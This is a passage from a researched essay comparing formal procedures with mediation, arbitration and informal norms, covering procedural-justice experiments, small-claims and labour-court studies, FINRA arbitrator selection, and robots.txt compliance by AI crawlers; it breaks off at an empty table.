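An experiment that John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind published in 1972 lends the argument some support. Diamond and Zeisel described it in their 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book, *Procedural Justice*. Half of the subjects first read a series of cases, most of which showed that a certain kind of action was unlawful. This led them to expect guilt. Every subject then judged a new case from fifty short statements of fact, 25 favouring each side. Some heard all fifty from a single presenter, as in a simplified version of European "inquisitorial" procedure. Others heard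 them from two presenters, one for the prosecution and one for the defence, as in the Anglo-American "adversary" system.

Subjects who had read the earlier cases generally found more defendants guilty, but their expectation affected them less when they heard from two opposing sides. Diamond and Zeisel suggested that people are wary of an advocate but less critical of a single presenter they assume is balanced. Whichever side came last had more influence.

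The experiment supports the claim that a decider with a preconception does better when someone has the job of arguing against it. An internal appeal may lack such a person, particularly if the reviewer sees little beyond what the automated system flagged. But the experiment is far from showing that mediation is prejudiced. Both versions were formal trials with a decider, and the "prejudice" was a belief about one kind of conduct that the subjects had picked up minutes earlier, which is a weak stand-in for racism. Diamond and Zeisel thought the inquisitorial version was close to parody, because lawyers in European courts do oppose each other and can question witnesses after the judge. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, a 1975 response to the experiment, Damaska warned that simulated trials distort matters by separating the facts from the legal judgment.

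Sociologists Gary LaFree and Christine Rack later tested Delgado's hypothesis in New Mexico's small-claims courts. Although arbitration has other problems, Delgado and colleagues' argument should apply less to it than to mediation, because an arbitrator usually holds a hearing under rules and has to decide on evidence.

Trina Grillo, a law professor who had worked as a mediator, described a different mechanism in *The Mediation Alternative* (1991). California required parents to try mediation before a court would hear a custody dispute. Mediators tended to steer parents away from the past and from blame, and toward planning for the future. A mother's complaint that the father had never looked after the children was an argument about fairness, but in mediation it could sound like bitterness. Grillo thought this particularly harmed women, because people already expected them to be accommodating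 and not to get angry. A woman could also lose out by caring more than her husband about keeping the peace, much like Mnookin and Kornhauser's parent who would not gamble.

Grillo's argument was mainly about compulsory mediation, and she did not object to mediation that people chose freely. In some counties the mediator could also recommend a result to the judge if the parents failed to agree, so refusing a proposal was risky. Supporters of mediation can answer that a good mediator notices when one side is dominating, and that a hostile trial is at least as hard on an anxious parent. Both sides may be right about different mediators, but a parent cannot choose a better mediator if the court assigns one.

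### Does a fair procedure feel fair?

Weak parties might prefer informality even if critics object to it. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues argued in *Procedure* that a democracy cannot identify acceptable procedures without considering the views of the people who go through them. Thibaut and Walker's experiments suggested that people in a real conflict often want someone else to decide. Subjects preferred to give a third party more control when their interests clearly clashed, when time was short and when a standard for deciding existed. Mediation also produced fewer settlements when interests clashed. But Diamond and Zeisel pointed out that the experimenters did not let subjects compromise, and compromise is how most people settle.

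Among formal procedures, people preferred the one that gave them more control over their case. *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* reports an experiment in which researchers led 111 male undergraduates to believe they were charged with wrongdoing they knew they had not committed. The students thought an adversary hearing was fairer than a non-adversary one. In Thibaut and Walker's research, students in the United States, Britain, France and Germany all preferred the adversary system, even though French and German courts are less adversarial. Diamond and Zeisel doubted that students were representative, since people with less education might be more willing to leave matters to a judge.

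Lind and Tom Tyler built on these findings in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), arguing that people care about having their say and being treated with respect, even apart from whether they win. When Lind and others interviewed Americans who had been through injury lawsuits, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (1990), those whose cases went to trial or court-run arbitration tended to rate the process as fairer than those whose cases settled by negotiation. Lawyers usually negotiate without the client in the room, so a settlement may give the client less of a say than a formal hearing would.

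However, feeling heard is not a reliable sign of being protected. In another experiment, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) gave students a work target set by someone else. Students who could comment only after the target was final still thought the process fairer than did students who could not comment at all. A company could therefore add a comment box to its appeals form, ignore every comment, and still leave some people feeling better treated.

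## When do informal norms protect people without any procedure?

A person who settles privately depends on what she can get from one opponent. An informal norm can protect her better, because other people enforce it by gossiping about whoever breaks it or refusing to deal with them. The best evidence for norms comes from studies of people who could have gone to court but mostly did not.

### Deals, cattle and diamonds

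Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 people from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. Many gave little thought to whether their deals would hold up in court. One packaging manufacturer checked four years of orders from the 1950s and found that between 60% and 75% lacked agreed terms because its printed form contradicted the customer's. Buyers often cancelled orders, and sellers usually asked only for the expenses they had already incurred, although the law would also have given them their lost profit. When something went wrong, the two sides worked it out by phone. They expected to do business again, and they knew that other firms might hear if they behaved badly.

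A norm can give a weak party more than the law does. Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, studied disputes over stray cattle in Shasta County, in rural northern California. The owner of a stray cow generally owed nothing for damage to unfenced land in "open range" areas, but had to pay in "closed range" areas. Residents behaved much the same in both. They agreed that good neighbours control their animals and help to put things right if the animals get out. A couple growing vegetables on a small plot in open range could therefore expect more from a rancher than a court would have given them. People put up with minor damage because they expected favours to even out over the years. If a rancher kept letting his cattle stray, his neighbours gossiped about him and some threatened to harm the animals, but they rarely hired lawyers.

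In the diamond and cotton trades, formal procedure and informal norms support each other. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, described how members of the New York Diamond Dealers Club sell valuable stones on a handshake, take their disputes to the club's own arbitrators, and rely on reputation to enforce the rulings. If a member doesn't pay what he owes, the club and exchanges abroad post his name, and he soon has nobody to trade with. She found a similar arrangement in the American cotton trade, where it had lasted since the mid-1800s. Cotton arbitrators decide cases quickly and cheaply and write down their reasons, and the losers generally pay promptly.

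### What made these norms work

A simple inequality captures most of the reasons. Let *G* be what someone gains by breaking a norm, *F* the value of the future dealings they would lose if people reacted, and *q* the chance that people find out and do react. Keeping to the norm pays when

*q* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a dealer could gain $50,000 by refusing to pay for a stone, and his future trade is worth $400,000 to him. He will pay if refusing carries more than a 12.5% chance of losing that trade. In a club that would post his name on the wall for not paying, the chance is close to 100%.

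Repeated dealing raises *F*. Shared information about people's conduct and sanctions that are easy to use, such as gossip or taking business elsewhere, raise *q*. In his 1991 book *Order Without Law*, Ellickson argued that good norms develop in close-knit groups, where information travels easily and many members have the power to punish. The second condition amounts to rough equality. When a car hit a cow on the highway, the driver was usually a stranger and the loss could be large, and the same ranchers then turned to insurers and lawyers.

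These conditions can also fade. In *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, Richman describes how diamond merchants have recently lost trust in one another and, with it, confidence in the industry's arbitration.

Repeated dealing does little to protect a party that cannot leave. American car dealers worked with their manufacturers for years, but many had put their savings into showrooms for one company's cars. The manufacturer could cancel a dealer's franchise and replace him, and some manufacturers used that threat to make dealers take cars they had not ordered. Losing one dealer cost the company little, so *F* was small. The dealers eventually organised and lobbied, and in 1956 Congress gave them the right to sue over bad faith, which led to the lawsuits that Macaulay later studied.

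Norms can also serve a group at the expense of outsiders. Ellickson predicted only that norms would benefit the group's members. Nineteenth-century whalers, for example, had customs about which ship owned a harpooned whale. These customs prevented quarrels but did not stop the ships from killing too many whales.

### A text file that asks crawlers to stay out

For more than thirty years, website owners have relied on an informal norm to manage crawlers, the programs that visit web pages and copy them. In 1994 Martijn Koster, who ran an early website, proposed that site owners list their wishes for crawlers in a text file called robots.txt. Nearly everyone involved had accepted the idea by that summer, according to the article *Robots.txt*.

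A site's robots.txt file sits at a fixed address and lists the pages that each named crawler should leave alone. A photographer who wants to keep her pictures out of OpenAI's training data can name GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and disallow the whole site. This works only if GPTBot requests the file, finds its own name and stays away. Nothing on the server stops a crawler that skips any of these steps. Internet engineers published a formal standard for the file in 2022, but compliance is still voluntary.

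The norm suited the web of 1994. Koster could call the person whose crawler had crashed his server, according to *A Text File and a Handshake*, a TinyFish company newsletter. Later, search engines had a reason to keep site owners happy because they needed pages to index, and they sent visitors in return.

AI answers weaken that exchange. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a replacement standard, cites the Pew Research Center's record of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. When an AI summary appeared, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits and a source inside the summary in 1%. When none appeared, they clicked an ordinary result in 15%. The searches that produce summaries may differ from the others, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap.

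### Do AI crawlers obey?

Informal norms can protect website owners from training crawlers run by large companies, which mostly obey robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, built two websites whose robots.txt disallowed AI crawlers and logged the visitors for the six months to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted, and seven of them obeyed. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's parent company ByteDance, read the file but did not obey it.

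AI assistants, which fetch a page when a user asks a question, have a worse record. Liu and colleagues also tested 23 crawlers that other companies ran for apps in ChatGPT's store. Twenty never requested the file, and only one reliably obeyed it.

OpenAI's assistant crawler, ChatGPT-User, became less compliant with robots.txt over two years. It obeyed the file when Liu and colleagues triggered a visit in November 2024. In March 2025, Cui, Zha and colleagues asked ChatGPT to summarise a disallowed page on their own server (*The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*). They logged ChatGPT-User reading robots.txt and fetching the page within the same second, although OpenAI promised at the time that the crawler would respect the file. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues did not see it request the file at all (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). OpenAI now says the rules "may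 not apply" because a person triggers these visits.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument. The 2022 standard does not mention visits that a user requests, and ordinary browsers don't check robots.txt either. But a browser shows the page and its adverts to a person, whereas an assistant may use it to write an answer that leaves the person no reason to visit. Whoever is right, OpenAI could reinterpret the norm on its own, and site owners could do little about it.

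Its competitors differ in whether they check the file. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's assistant crawler had requested it within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, while xAI's never requested it. The test sites allowed every crawler, so the results show which companies check the rules but not whether Anthropic follows them. xAI's crawler also presented itself as an ordinary browser and used 7,774 addresses for 8,286 requests. Site owners can't complain about a visitor they can't identify, so in such cases *q* is close to zero.

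A company can also end up with disallowed text without sending its own crawler. Cui and colleagues examined FineWeb, a widely used training dataset drawn from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the web. They found that the dataset included 197,151 web addresses from 75 sites whose policies prohibit AI training. A site owner may know to disallow GPTBot but not Common Crawl's crawler, whose copies anyone can use.

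### What site owners did instead

Many people who would want to use robots.txt don't know about it or can't change it. Of the 203 artists Liu and colleagues surveyed, 59% had never heard of it. Among the hosting services that artists used most, only the paid version of Wix let them edit the file directly. Squarespace offered a simple switch for refusing AI crawlers, but only 49 of the 293 Squarespace artists in the sample had turned it on. Popular sites refuse more often. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited sites disallowed GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000.

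Some site owners no longer rely on robots.txt requests and have their servers refuse AI crawlers. In October 2024 at least 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two crawler names associated with Anthropic, and almost none of those sites also listed the names in robots.txt. Blocking by name fails against a crawler that poses as a browser. Google's main crawler collects pages for both search and AI training, so a site that blocks it can disappear from search results. An owner who wants to refuse only the training still has to ask through robots.txt. Blocking AI crawlers may also reduce traffic in other ways. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) cites a study by Zhao and Berman, who found lower traffic at large news publishers that block AI crawlers than at those that don't.

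Publishers with bargaining power have sold access. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot, and many of them belonged to companies that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast. An individual artist is unlikely to get such an offer. A site can instead charge for each visit, but Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse a page fetched for one user to answer others, so a single payment may cover many answers.

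Others have gone to court. Liu and colleagues counted more than thirty copyright lawsuits in progress, and authors have since won a large settlement from Anthropic.

There are also several proposals for improving on robots.txt. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, has added a line that lets sites state separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). The terms.txt proposal covers consent and payment. A crawler can ignore a detailed request as easily as a simple one, so two other changes seem more promising. Internet engineers are working on a way for crawlers to prove their identity with a cryptographic signature. Sites could then treat each company according to its record. The European Union has also moved the norm closer to law. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI models,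 a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt.

### Which AI relationships meet the conditions?

The table compares some of these relationships with those between model developers and their customers. The entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Relationship | Repeated dealing | Close-knit group | Shared information | Cheap, effective sanctions | Rough equality |
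|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond dealers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Car dealer and manufacturer | yes | no | some | no | no |
| Website owner and AI crawler | yes | no | little | no | no |
| Researchers in an open-source AI community | yes | yes | yes | yes | mostly |
| Large customer and model developer | yes | partly | some | yes | mostly |
| Ordinary user and model developer | yes | no | little | no | no |

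Open-source AI researchers come closest to the diamond dealers. In 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V. Within days, people noticed that it closely resembled a model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. Llama3-V could read characters from ancient bamboo strips, a skill the Chinese team had taught its model with unpublished data. The students apologised publicly, and the model came down. Nobody needed a court, because anyone could download both models and compare them, and the students cared what other researchers thought. But such quick judgments can hurt innocent people, since no rule entitles the accused to a hearing first.

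Large customers are in much the same position as Macaulay's manufacturers. A bank that spends $5 million a year on a model can phone its account manager, and the developer has good reason to fix the problem that day. But such customers don't rely on goodwill alone. Later interviews with innovative companies found that they too depended on informal enforcement, but negotiated their contracts carefully and consulted them when trouble arose.

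An ordinary user also deals with the developer repeatedly, but her business is worth very little to it. Suppose a wrongly banned user would have brought in $100 of future profit, a careful review costs $15, and one appeal in ten is justified, which is roughly the rate at which Anthropic's appeals succeed. The developer then spends $150 on reviews for each $100 customer it gets back. Careful reviews lose money unless wrongful bans also drive away at least one other customer for every two mistakes, and few other customers will hear about a particular ban. Some users have recovered their accounts by complaining in public, but mostly people with an audience can count on that.

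## What do studies comparing the two find?

An ordinary user whom no norm protects must either use a formal procedure or settle privately, and critics give good reasons to distrust both. A fair comparison requires similar disputes that went through each. Few researchers have managed one, and most of those studied small claims, which are reasonably similar to the cooking creator's dispute but much less similar to Garcia's.

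### Small claims in Albuquerque

LaFree and Rack's *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (1996) studied a New Mexico court that heard claims of up to $5,000. It tested whether women and ethnic minorities did worse than white men, and whether the gap was wider in mediation, as Delgado and colleagues had predicted.

The researchers collected 323 cases that a judge had decided and 280 that had gone to a mediation centre, all filed in 1990 and 1991. They drew the mediation cases at random from newly contested claims, but parties could refuse to mediate, and claimants with lawyers refused more often. Volunteers ran the sessions, usually in pairs. The centre had given them at least 40 hours of training and told them not to predict what a court would do.

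For each case, LaFree and Rack calculated the money awarded or agreed as a percentage of the money claimed. A claimant who asked for $1,000 and got $600 scored 60%. The average was 65% in court and 61% in mediation. Results varied so much from case to case that the true difference could plausibly be anything from 12 points in favour of court to 4 points in favour of mediation.

Neither average is strong evidence of how weak parties fared, because almost half of the claimants were businesses and about a quarter of the cases were debt collection. In a debt collection case, a high score means that a company got most of what it claimed.

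The 61% also leaves out the 94 mediations that ended without agreement, because there was no sum to measure. If all 94 claimants had then given up, the average for everyone who tried mediation would have been about 38%. If they had all gone on to court and won the average award, it would have been about 63%. In 78 of the 323 court cases, the parties had already tried mediation without reaching agreement, so the court group included some of the disputes that were hardest to settle.

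LaFree and Rack also dropped 43 cases, 32 of them mediated, that ended in something other than money, such as a repair. After further small exclusions, they had 306 court cases and 153 mediated ones. The table gives the average recovery for each group of claimants. Most of the minority claimants were Hispanic. "Anglo" is the usual word in the American Southwest for non-Hispanic white people.

| Claimants | Court | Mediation |
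|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 73.5% (132 cases) | 71.2% (54 cases) |
| Anglo women | 60.1% (67 cases) | 68.9% (51 cases) |
| Minority men | 55.3% (70 cases) | 39.8% (27 cases) |
| Minority women | 65.3% (37 cases) | 45.8% (21 cases) |

Minority men recovered 18 points less than Anglo men in court and 31 points less in mediation. The groups brought different kinds of cases, so these gaps don't prove that anyone treated minority men worse. LaFree and Rack therefore adjusted for nine features of each case, including the size of the claim, whether it was a debt collection and whether each side had a lawyer.

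In court, no significant gap remained. Women and minorities had recovered less there largely because they were more often one-shotters, less often had lawyers, and had fewer collection cases. In mediation, minority men still recovered about 20 points less than Anglo men, but the group included only 27 minority men, so the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 36 points. Minority women recovered about 15 points less, which was not statistically significant.

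The results were different for defendants. In mediation, minority defendants paid no more than Anglo men after the adjustment, and Anglo women may have paid somewhat less. Anglo women also did well as claimants, so the study gives little support to Grillo's worry about women in mediation, although she was writing about custody, not unpaid bills.

Experience mattered more in court than in mediation. In court, claimants with a lawyer recovered 28 points more than similar claimants without one. In mediation the difference was only 4 points and could easily have been due to chance. Individuals who were sued paid 14 points more than businesses in court and 9 points more in mediation, though the mediation figure is less certain. Debt collectors did more than 20 points better than other claimants in both places. Lawyers may choose stronger cases, which would exaggerate their effect. Even so, Galanter's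 theory described the court fairly well and Delgado's described the mediation centre, though both places handled the same kinds of claims.

### Who the mediators were

The gap between Anglo and minority claimants in mediation also depended on the mediators' ethnicity. With two Anglo mediators, Anglo claimants recovered 72% of what they asked for and minority claimants 37%. With one mediator from each group, the figures were 76% and 41%. With two minority mediators, they were 61% and 50%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

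These results don't show that minority claimants need minority mediators. Only 16 minority claimants had two minority mediators, so a single claimant getting full payment instead of nothing would move their average by 6 points. And about half of the narrowing in the gap between minority and Anglo claimants came from Anglo claimants doing worse rather than minority claimants doing better.

The most extreme result comes from even fewer people. The six minority women whose mediators were both women recovered 6% of their claims on average, compared with 67% in the other cases that two women mediated.

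LaFree and Rack also interviewed participants and suggest reasons for the gap. Defendants conceded less to minority claimants, and Anglo mediators tended to treat an Anglo's demand for money as fixed but a minority claimant's as negotiable. In one vandalism case, a Hispanic man had witnesses, and his Anglo neighbours had already admitted most of the damage, but the two Anglo mediators described him as rigid and concentrated on helping the neighbours work out what they wanted.

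The third reason is that minority claimants settled for something other than money about twice as often as Anglo claimants did (26% against 12.5%). One Hispanic claimant, who owned a jewellery business, had sued an Anglo businessman for damaging a silver belt buckle. She told the interviewers that she was unhappy with the settlement and had been uncomfortable confronting him, but that she was very satisfied with the outcome. Mediation gave her something a judge probably would not have if she valued peace more than the money, but if she only wanted the confrontation to end, she lost the price of the buckle.

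### Do people pay what they agree to?

An award helps the winner only if the other side pays it. *Small Claims Mediation in Maine* (McEwen and Maiman, 1981) compared three small-claims courts that offered mediation with three that did not. People who mediated were more satisfied, more often thought the outcome fair and were much more likely to comply with it. *Mediation in Small Claims Court* (McEwen and Maiman, 1984) found that defendants were nearly twice as likely to comply fully with a mediated outcome as with a judgment. It attributed part of the difference to the terms of the settlements and part to the pressure people feel to keep a promise.

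The Manhattan survey suggested that better compliance can outweigh a smaller award, and some claimants in Albuquerque seem to have reasoned this way. Several Anglo women there were lawyers collecting debts, and some of them preferred mediation because they expected to collect more. One said she let debtors tell her how much they could afford. Better compliance therefore helps repeat players too.

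Vidmar (1984), in *The Small Claims Court*, used evidence from an Ontario court to give a less flattering explanation for mediation's success. Many defendants admit owing part of the claim. Suppose a claimant asks for $1,000 and the defendant has always accepted owing $400. A $400 settlement looks like a compromise, but the claimant has won nothing on the disputed $600. The defendant will also probably pay, because he never denied owing the $400. Vidmar found that one side won everything in a large share of mediations, and that admitted liability partly explained both the compromises and the compliance.

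In *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics* (1986), McEwen and Maiman reanalysed some of Vidmar's data and concluded that whether a case went to mediation or to a judge still predicted its outcome better than any feature of the case did. Vidmar analysed the Ontario data again in *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes* (1987) and found that admitted liability was the stronger predictor.

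The Albuquerque data suggest how two careful teams could disagree like this. Court claimants recovered 65% of what they claimed and mediation claimants 61%, which was not a significant difference. LaFree and Rack also tried Vidmar's measure, which subtracts whatever the defendant had admitted from both the claim and the award. Court claimants then recovered 61% of the disputed money and mediation claimants about 52%, a significant difference. Defendants in mediation had admitted more, so more of the money claimants received there had never been in dispute. Both measures are useful, the first to a claimant who needs the cash and the second to one who wants to know whether she gave in.

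Wissler (1995), in *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, examined the same disagreement in four district courts around Boston. She compared people who had settled in mediation, people who had gone straight to trial and people who had gone to trial after mediation failed. She concluded that the differences came from the procedures and not from the kinds of disputes or people each attracted. This favours McEwen and Maiman, though no comparison of this kind can rule out that people who agree to a settlement were more willing to pay from the start.

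Small-claims courts are also less formal than the courtrooms that Delgado and Fiss defended. Bernard (2008) points out in *Minorities, Mediation, and Method* that most of them do not apply the ordinary rules of evidence and procedure. The full protections of a trial are available mainly to people who can pay for them, and most of the people Delgado wanted to protect cannot.

Bernard, a law professor in Oklahoma City, read four years of reports by student mediators, including about 125 cases involving minorities. She thought that gender mattered more than ethnicity in these sessions, and class more than either. She acknowledges that these are impressions, and mediators may not notice their own prejudices. She concluded that small-claims mediation can be fair if it works alongside a judge, who takes the case back when the mediator sees one side overpowering the other.

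### Telling workers what their cases are worth

Randomised experiments, like the trials of legal help, avoid the problem that different kinds of people may choose different procedures, but they are rare in law. *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) cites a review that found only 50 in the United States between 1963 and 2015, mostly on mediation and other alternatives to court.

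Sadka and colleagues ran an experiment in Mexico City's labour court, where dismissed workers sue for severance pay. The law entitles most dismissed workers to at least 90 days' wages, but in the finished cases the researchers examined, workers collected about half of the legal minimum on average. Workers collected something in only 24% of the cases that ended in a judge's decision. Many lost, and many others won but collected nothing because their employers had hidden their assets or gone bankrupt. About 30% of the cases filed in 2011 were still open at the end of 2015.

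Most workers knew little of this. Those who came to the court for advice before suing estimated their chance of winning at 89% on average, and only 27% of the workers surveyed at hearings knew that the law promised 90 days' pay. Many hired private lawyers, who typically charged about $100 upfront and 30% of any winnings. These lawyers asked for 86% more than the court's free public lawyers did in similar cases, but recovered no more. About 40% of their clients ended up worse off than if they had never sued.

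The researchers used up to 5,000 completed cases to predict the likely outcomes of new ones. They selected cases at random, in some phases by randomly selecting days, and gave the people at those hearings a printed prediction for their own case. A member of the research team explained it for about five minutes, and both sides could then talk to a court conciliator. In the first phase, about 11% of cases with the prediction settled that day, compared with 6% of those without it. In the second, the figures were about 20% and 16%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. A leaflet that only advertised the conciliators made no difference, so the prediction itself seems to have mattered.

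Workers came to only 18% of hearings. When they did, the sheet raised the chance of settling that day by about 13 percentage points, and 11 points of that remained three and a half years later. The sheet had no effect when only the worker's lawyer received it, and Sadka and colleagues infer that private lawyers did not pass the information on. A lawyer with 30 other cases can take more risk on each one than an unemployed client can take on her only case, so the worker was a one-shotter in relation to her own lawyer as well as to her employer.

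It is harder to tell whether the extra settlements helped workers. Most came from cases that would otherwise have ended in a judgment paying the worker nothing. The average payout, adjusted for delay, did not change significantly, but workers who saw the sheet in person did gain on a measure that gives more weight to small sums than to large ones. The sheet probably helped many workers get something instead of nothing, while a few settled claims that would have won a large award.

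In the third phase, the researchers gave the sheet to workers who had not yet hired a lawyer or sued. The sheet raised the share who settled within two months by about 6 percentage points, from 39%. Workers who received it were also 7% less likely to report going without food or being unable to pay for basic services.

The experiment shows that settling was better for typical workers than going to an unusually slow court whose judgments employers could often ignore, and that workers settled more once they knew this. It doesn't show that settling is better in general. If employers had paid winners promptly, the same sheet might have persuaded workers to hold out for more. The cooking creator has no such sheet. The platform could probably produce one from its records of past appeals, but if her chances are good, it has little reason to tell her.

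### Legal help where custom is unfair

People treated badly under informal custom have the most to gain from an alternative. In rural Liberia, people can take a dispute to a chief or elders under customary law, or to a magistrate under state law. The customary process is nearer and cheaper and is meant to restore relationships, but it can be biased against some people, such as women with claims against men.

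Justin Sandefur and Bilal Siddiqi offered some Liberians free help from community paralegals, local people with some legal training who mediated disputes and spoke up for clients. Sadka and colleagues cite the experiment as one of the few from a low-income country. Sandefur and Siddiqi also surveyed more than 4,500 disputes to see who used formal law and who used custom. Access to formal law was especially valuable to people whom custom disadvantaged, including women in disputes with men.

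The offer of help also improved food security, by 0.24 standard deviations for households and 0.38 for children. A gain of 0.24 would make the median household more food secure than about 59% of the households without help. That is a large effect for an offer of legal advice, although it is based on people's own reports of whether they had enough to eat.

The paralegals mostly settled disputes in the village rather than in court, but they knew the law and could take a case further if the other side refused to be reasonable. The trial therefore supports informal resolution backed by formal law more than it supports sending everyone before a magistrate. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the paralegals' legal knowledge and how much from having a free, sympathetic helper.

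### Why the reviewers could not decide

In 2017 Gilat Bachar and Deborah Hensler reviewed 38 studies, published over three decades, of whether mediation and arbitration are biased. Shack (2018), in *The Role of Prejudice and Bias in ADR*, reports that the results were mixed and contradictory and that the studies lacked rigour. Bachar and Hensler's title states their conclusion, "We Still Don't Know", but they thought the results pointed towards women and minority men doing worse in mediation than white men. The Albuquerque results fit that pattern for minority men, but not for Anglo women.

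The findings are uncertain partly because the studies are small. To learn whether informality widens the gap between two groups, a researcher has to measure the gap in both court and mediation and compare the results. If recoveries vary as much as they did in Albuquerque, a study would need roughly 600 cases for each group in each setting, or 2,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the gaps. LaFree and Rack had 459 cases, and only 48 involved minority claimants in mediation. A study of that size can detect a very large bias but will usually miss a moderate one, so small studies can easily reach opposite conclusions.

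Online courts may eventually supply enough cases to compare the two. Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy, in *Are Litigation Outcome Disparities Inevitable*, found that differences in outcome between groups of litigants faded when proceedings moved online, possibly because the change reduced implicit bias. Shack's article also mentions research, collected by the law professor Nancy Welsh, suggesting that people of lower status are more willing to speak up online than in person. Both findings favour written or remote procedures, but they don't favour formal over informal ones, because a mediator can work online as easily as a judge.

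## What happens when the stronger party writes the procedure?

In most of those studies, neither side had designed the court or mediation centre that handled the dispute. But a user in a dispute with an AI company often has to follow a procedure the company chose in its terms of service. Besides an arbitration clause, those terms may include a class waiver, which stops customers from bringing their claims together, and a liability cap, which limits how much the company can owe, whatever harm it did.

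The class waiver mainly defeats small claims, like those of the 50,000 users overcharged by $200 each, who had reason to sue only as a group. The cap mainly defeats large claims, since a family that has lost $500,000 but can recover only $100 has no financial reason to file, and no lawyer will work for a share of $100.

American courts usually enforce arbitration clauses and class waivers. *Arbitration Nation* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019) reports that the Supreme Court began expanding the Federal Arbitration Act in the 1980s and has since told lower courts to uphold class waivers in almost all circumstances. In 2017 Congress overturned a federal rule that would have protected consumers' right to join class actions.

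Arbitration is usually faster than a lawsuit, and its rules can look very fair because both sides present evidence to a neutral person they helped choose.

### Choosing the arbitrator

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 5,000 disputes between American investors and their financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. Nearly all brokerage contracts send these disputes to arbitration run by FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator. For each seat on a panel, a computer draws a random list of arbitrators, usually ten in the period studied. From 2007 each side could strike up to four of them and rank the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking got the case.

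The rules treat both sides identically, but brokerage firms arbitrate repeatedly, and some reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike. Suppose the ten arbitrators on a list would award 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of a $10,000 claim. Each side strikes four, and the case goes at random to someone neither side has struck. If both sides know the arbitrators' records, the firm strikes the four most generous and the investor strikes the four least generous. The remaining two would award 50% and 60%, so the investor can expect $5,500, which is also the average for the whole list. If only the firm knows the records, the investor strikes four at random. The case is then equally likely to go to any of the six least generous arbitrators, and she can expect $3,500.

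Real arbitrators also differ widely. Egan and colleagues found that an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, after adjusting for the allegations, the financial product, the adviser's record and other factors. On the median claim of $240,000, that is $33,600.

In the 536 cases where the full lists were available, arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be selected than those who gave above-average awards. The lists were random, so this was probably because firms were better at striking names. Before 2007, firms could strike as many names as they liked, and their advantage fell by more than half after a limit was introduced that year. Investors with lawyers who specialised in these disputes got arbitrators who awarded about 8 points more than the arbitrators of investors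 without a lawyer.

Arbitrators have a reason to adapt, because FINRA pays them only for the cases they hear. Egan and colleagues modelled an arbitrator who thinks the fair award is *b* but actually awards *a*, both as shares of the claim. Being on a list is worth

*P* × (*fee* − *θ* × |*a* − *b*|)

to her, where *P* is her chance of getting the case and *θ* is how much she minds departing from her own view. The researchers set the fee at $1,200 and estimated *θ* at $10,000, so each percentage point of departure costs her the equivalent of $100. Suppose she has a 10% chance of getting the case if she awards what she thinks is fair, and a 20% chance if she awards 5 points less. Being fair is worth 10% of $1,200, or $120. Being less generous is worth 20% of $700, or $140, so she lowers her awards. Other arbitrators do the same, and investors receive less whoever hears the case.

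Investors received 53% of their claims on average. Egan and colleagues estimate that they would have received 61% if neither side had helped choose the arbitrator, a difference of about $60,000 on an average claim. About 60% of the loss arises because firms are better at striking names from the list of arbitrators, and the other 40% because arbitrators compete to be chosen by lowering their awards. An investor with an expert lawyer can strike names as well as the firm does, but she still faces arbitrators who have all lowered their awards.

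The model also suggests that some sensible-looking reforms would backfire. Doubling arbitrators' pay would cut the average award by about 6 points, because arbitrators would have more to lose by displeasing firms. Letting each side strike six names instead of four would have a similar effect, since firms use their strikes better. A longer list would help investors. In 2017 FINRA lengthened some lists from 10 names to 15 but also raised the strikes from four to six, and the model predicts that investors lose slightly on balance.

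The $60,000 figure depends on the model, which treats arbitrators' own opinions as the standard of a fair award. The finding that firms end up with friendlier arbitrators depends much less on the model. Letting the parties choose arbitrators also makes awards about a quarter less variable than random assignment would, so an investor who cannot risk an unusually low award might accept a somewhat lower average.

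### Employees in arbitration and in court

Many American employers also require arbitration. Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* examined 1,213 awards made between 2003 and 2007 in cases that the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider, administered under procedures written by employers. Employees won 21.4% of the cases, counting any award of money as a win, and the median award was $36,500. The table compares these results with those of court trials. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, compares the same figures in *Comparison of outcomes of employment arbitration and litigation*. All sums are in 2005 dollars.

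| Procedure | Employees who won | Median award to winners | Average result, counting losses as zero | Average time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
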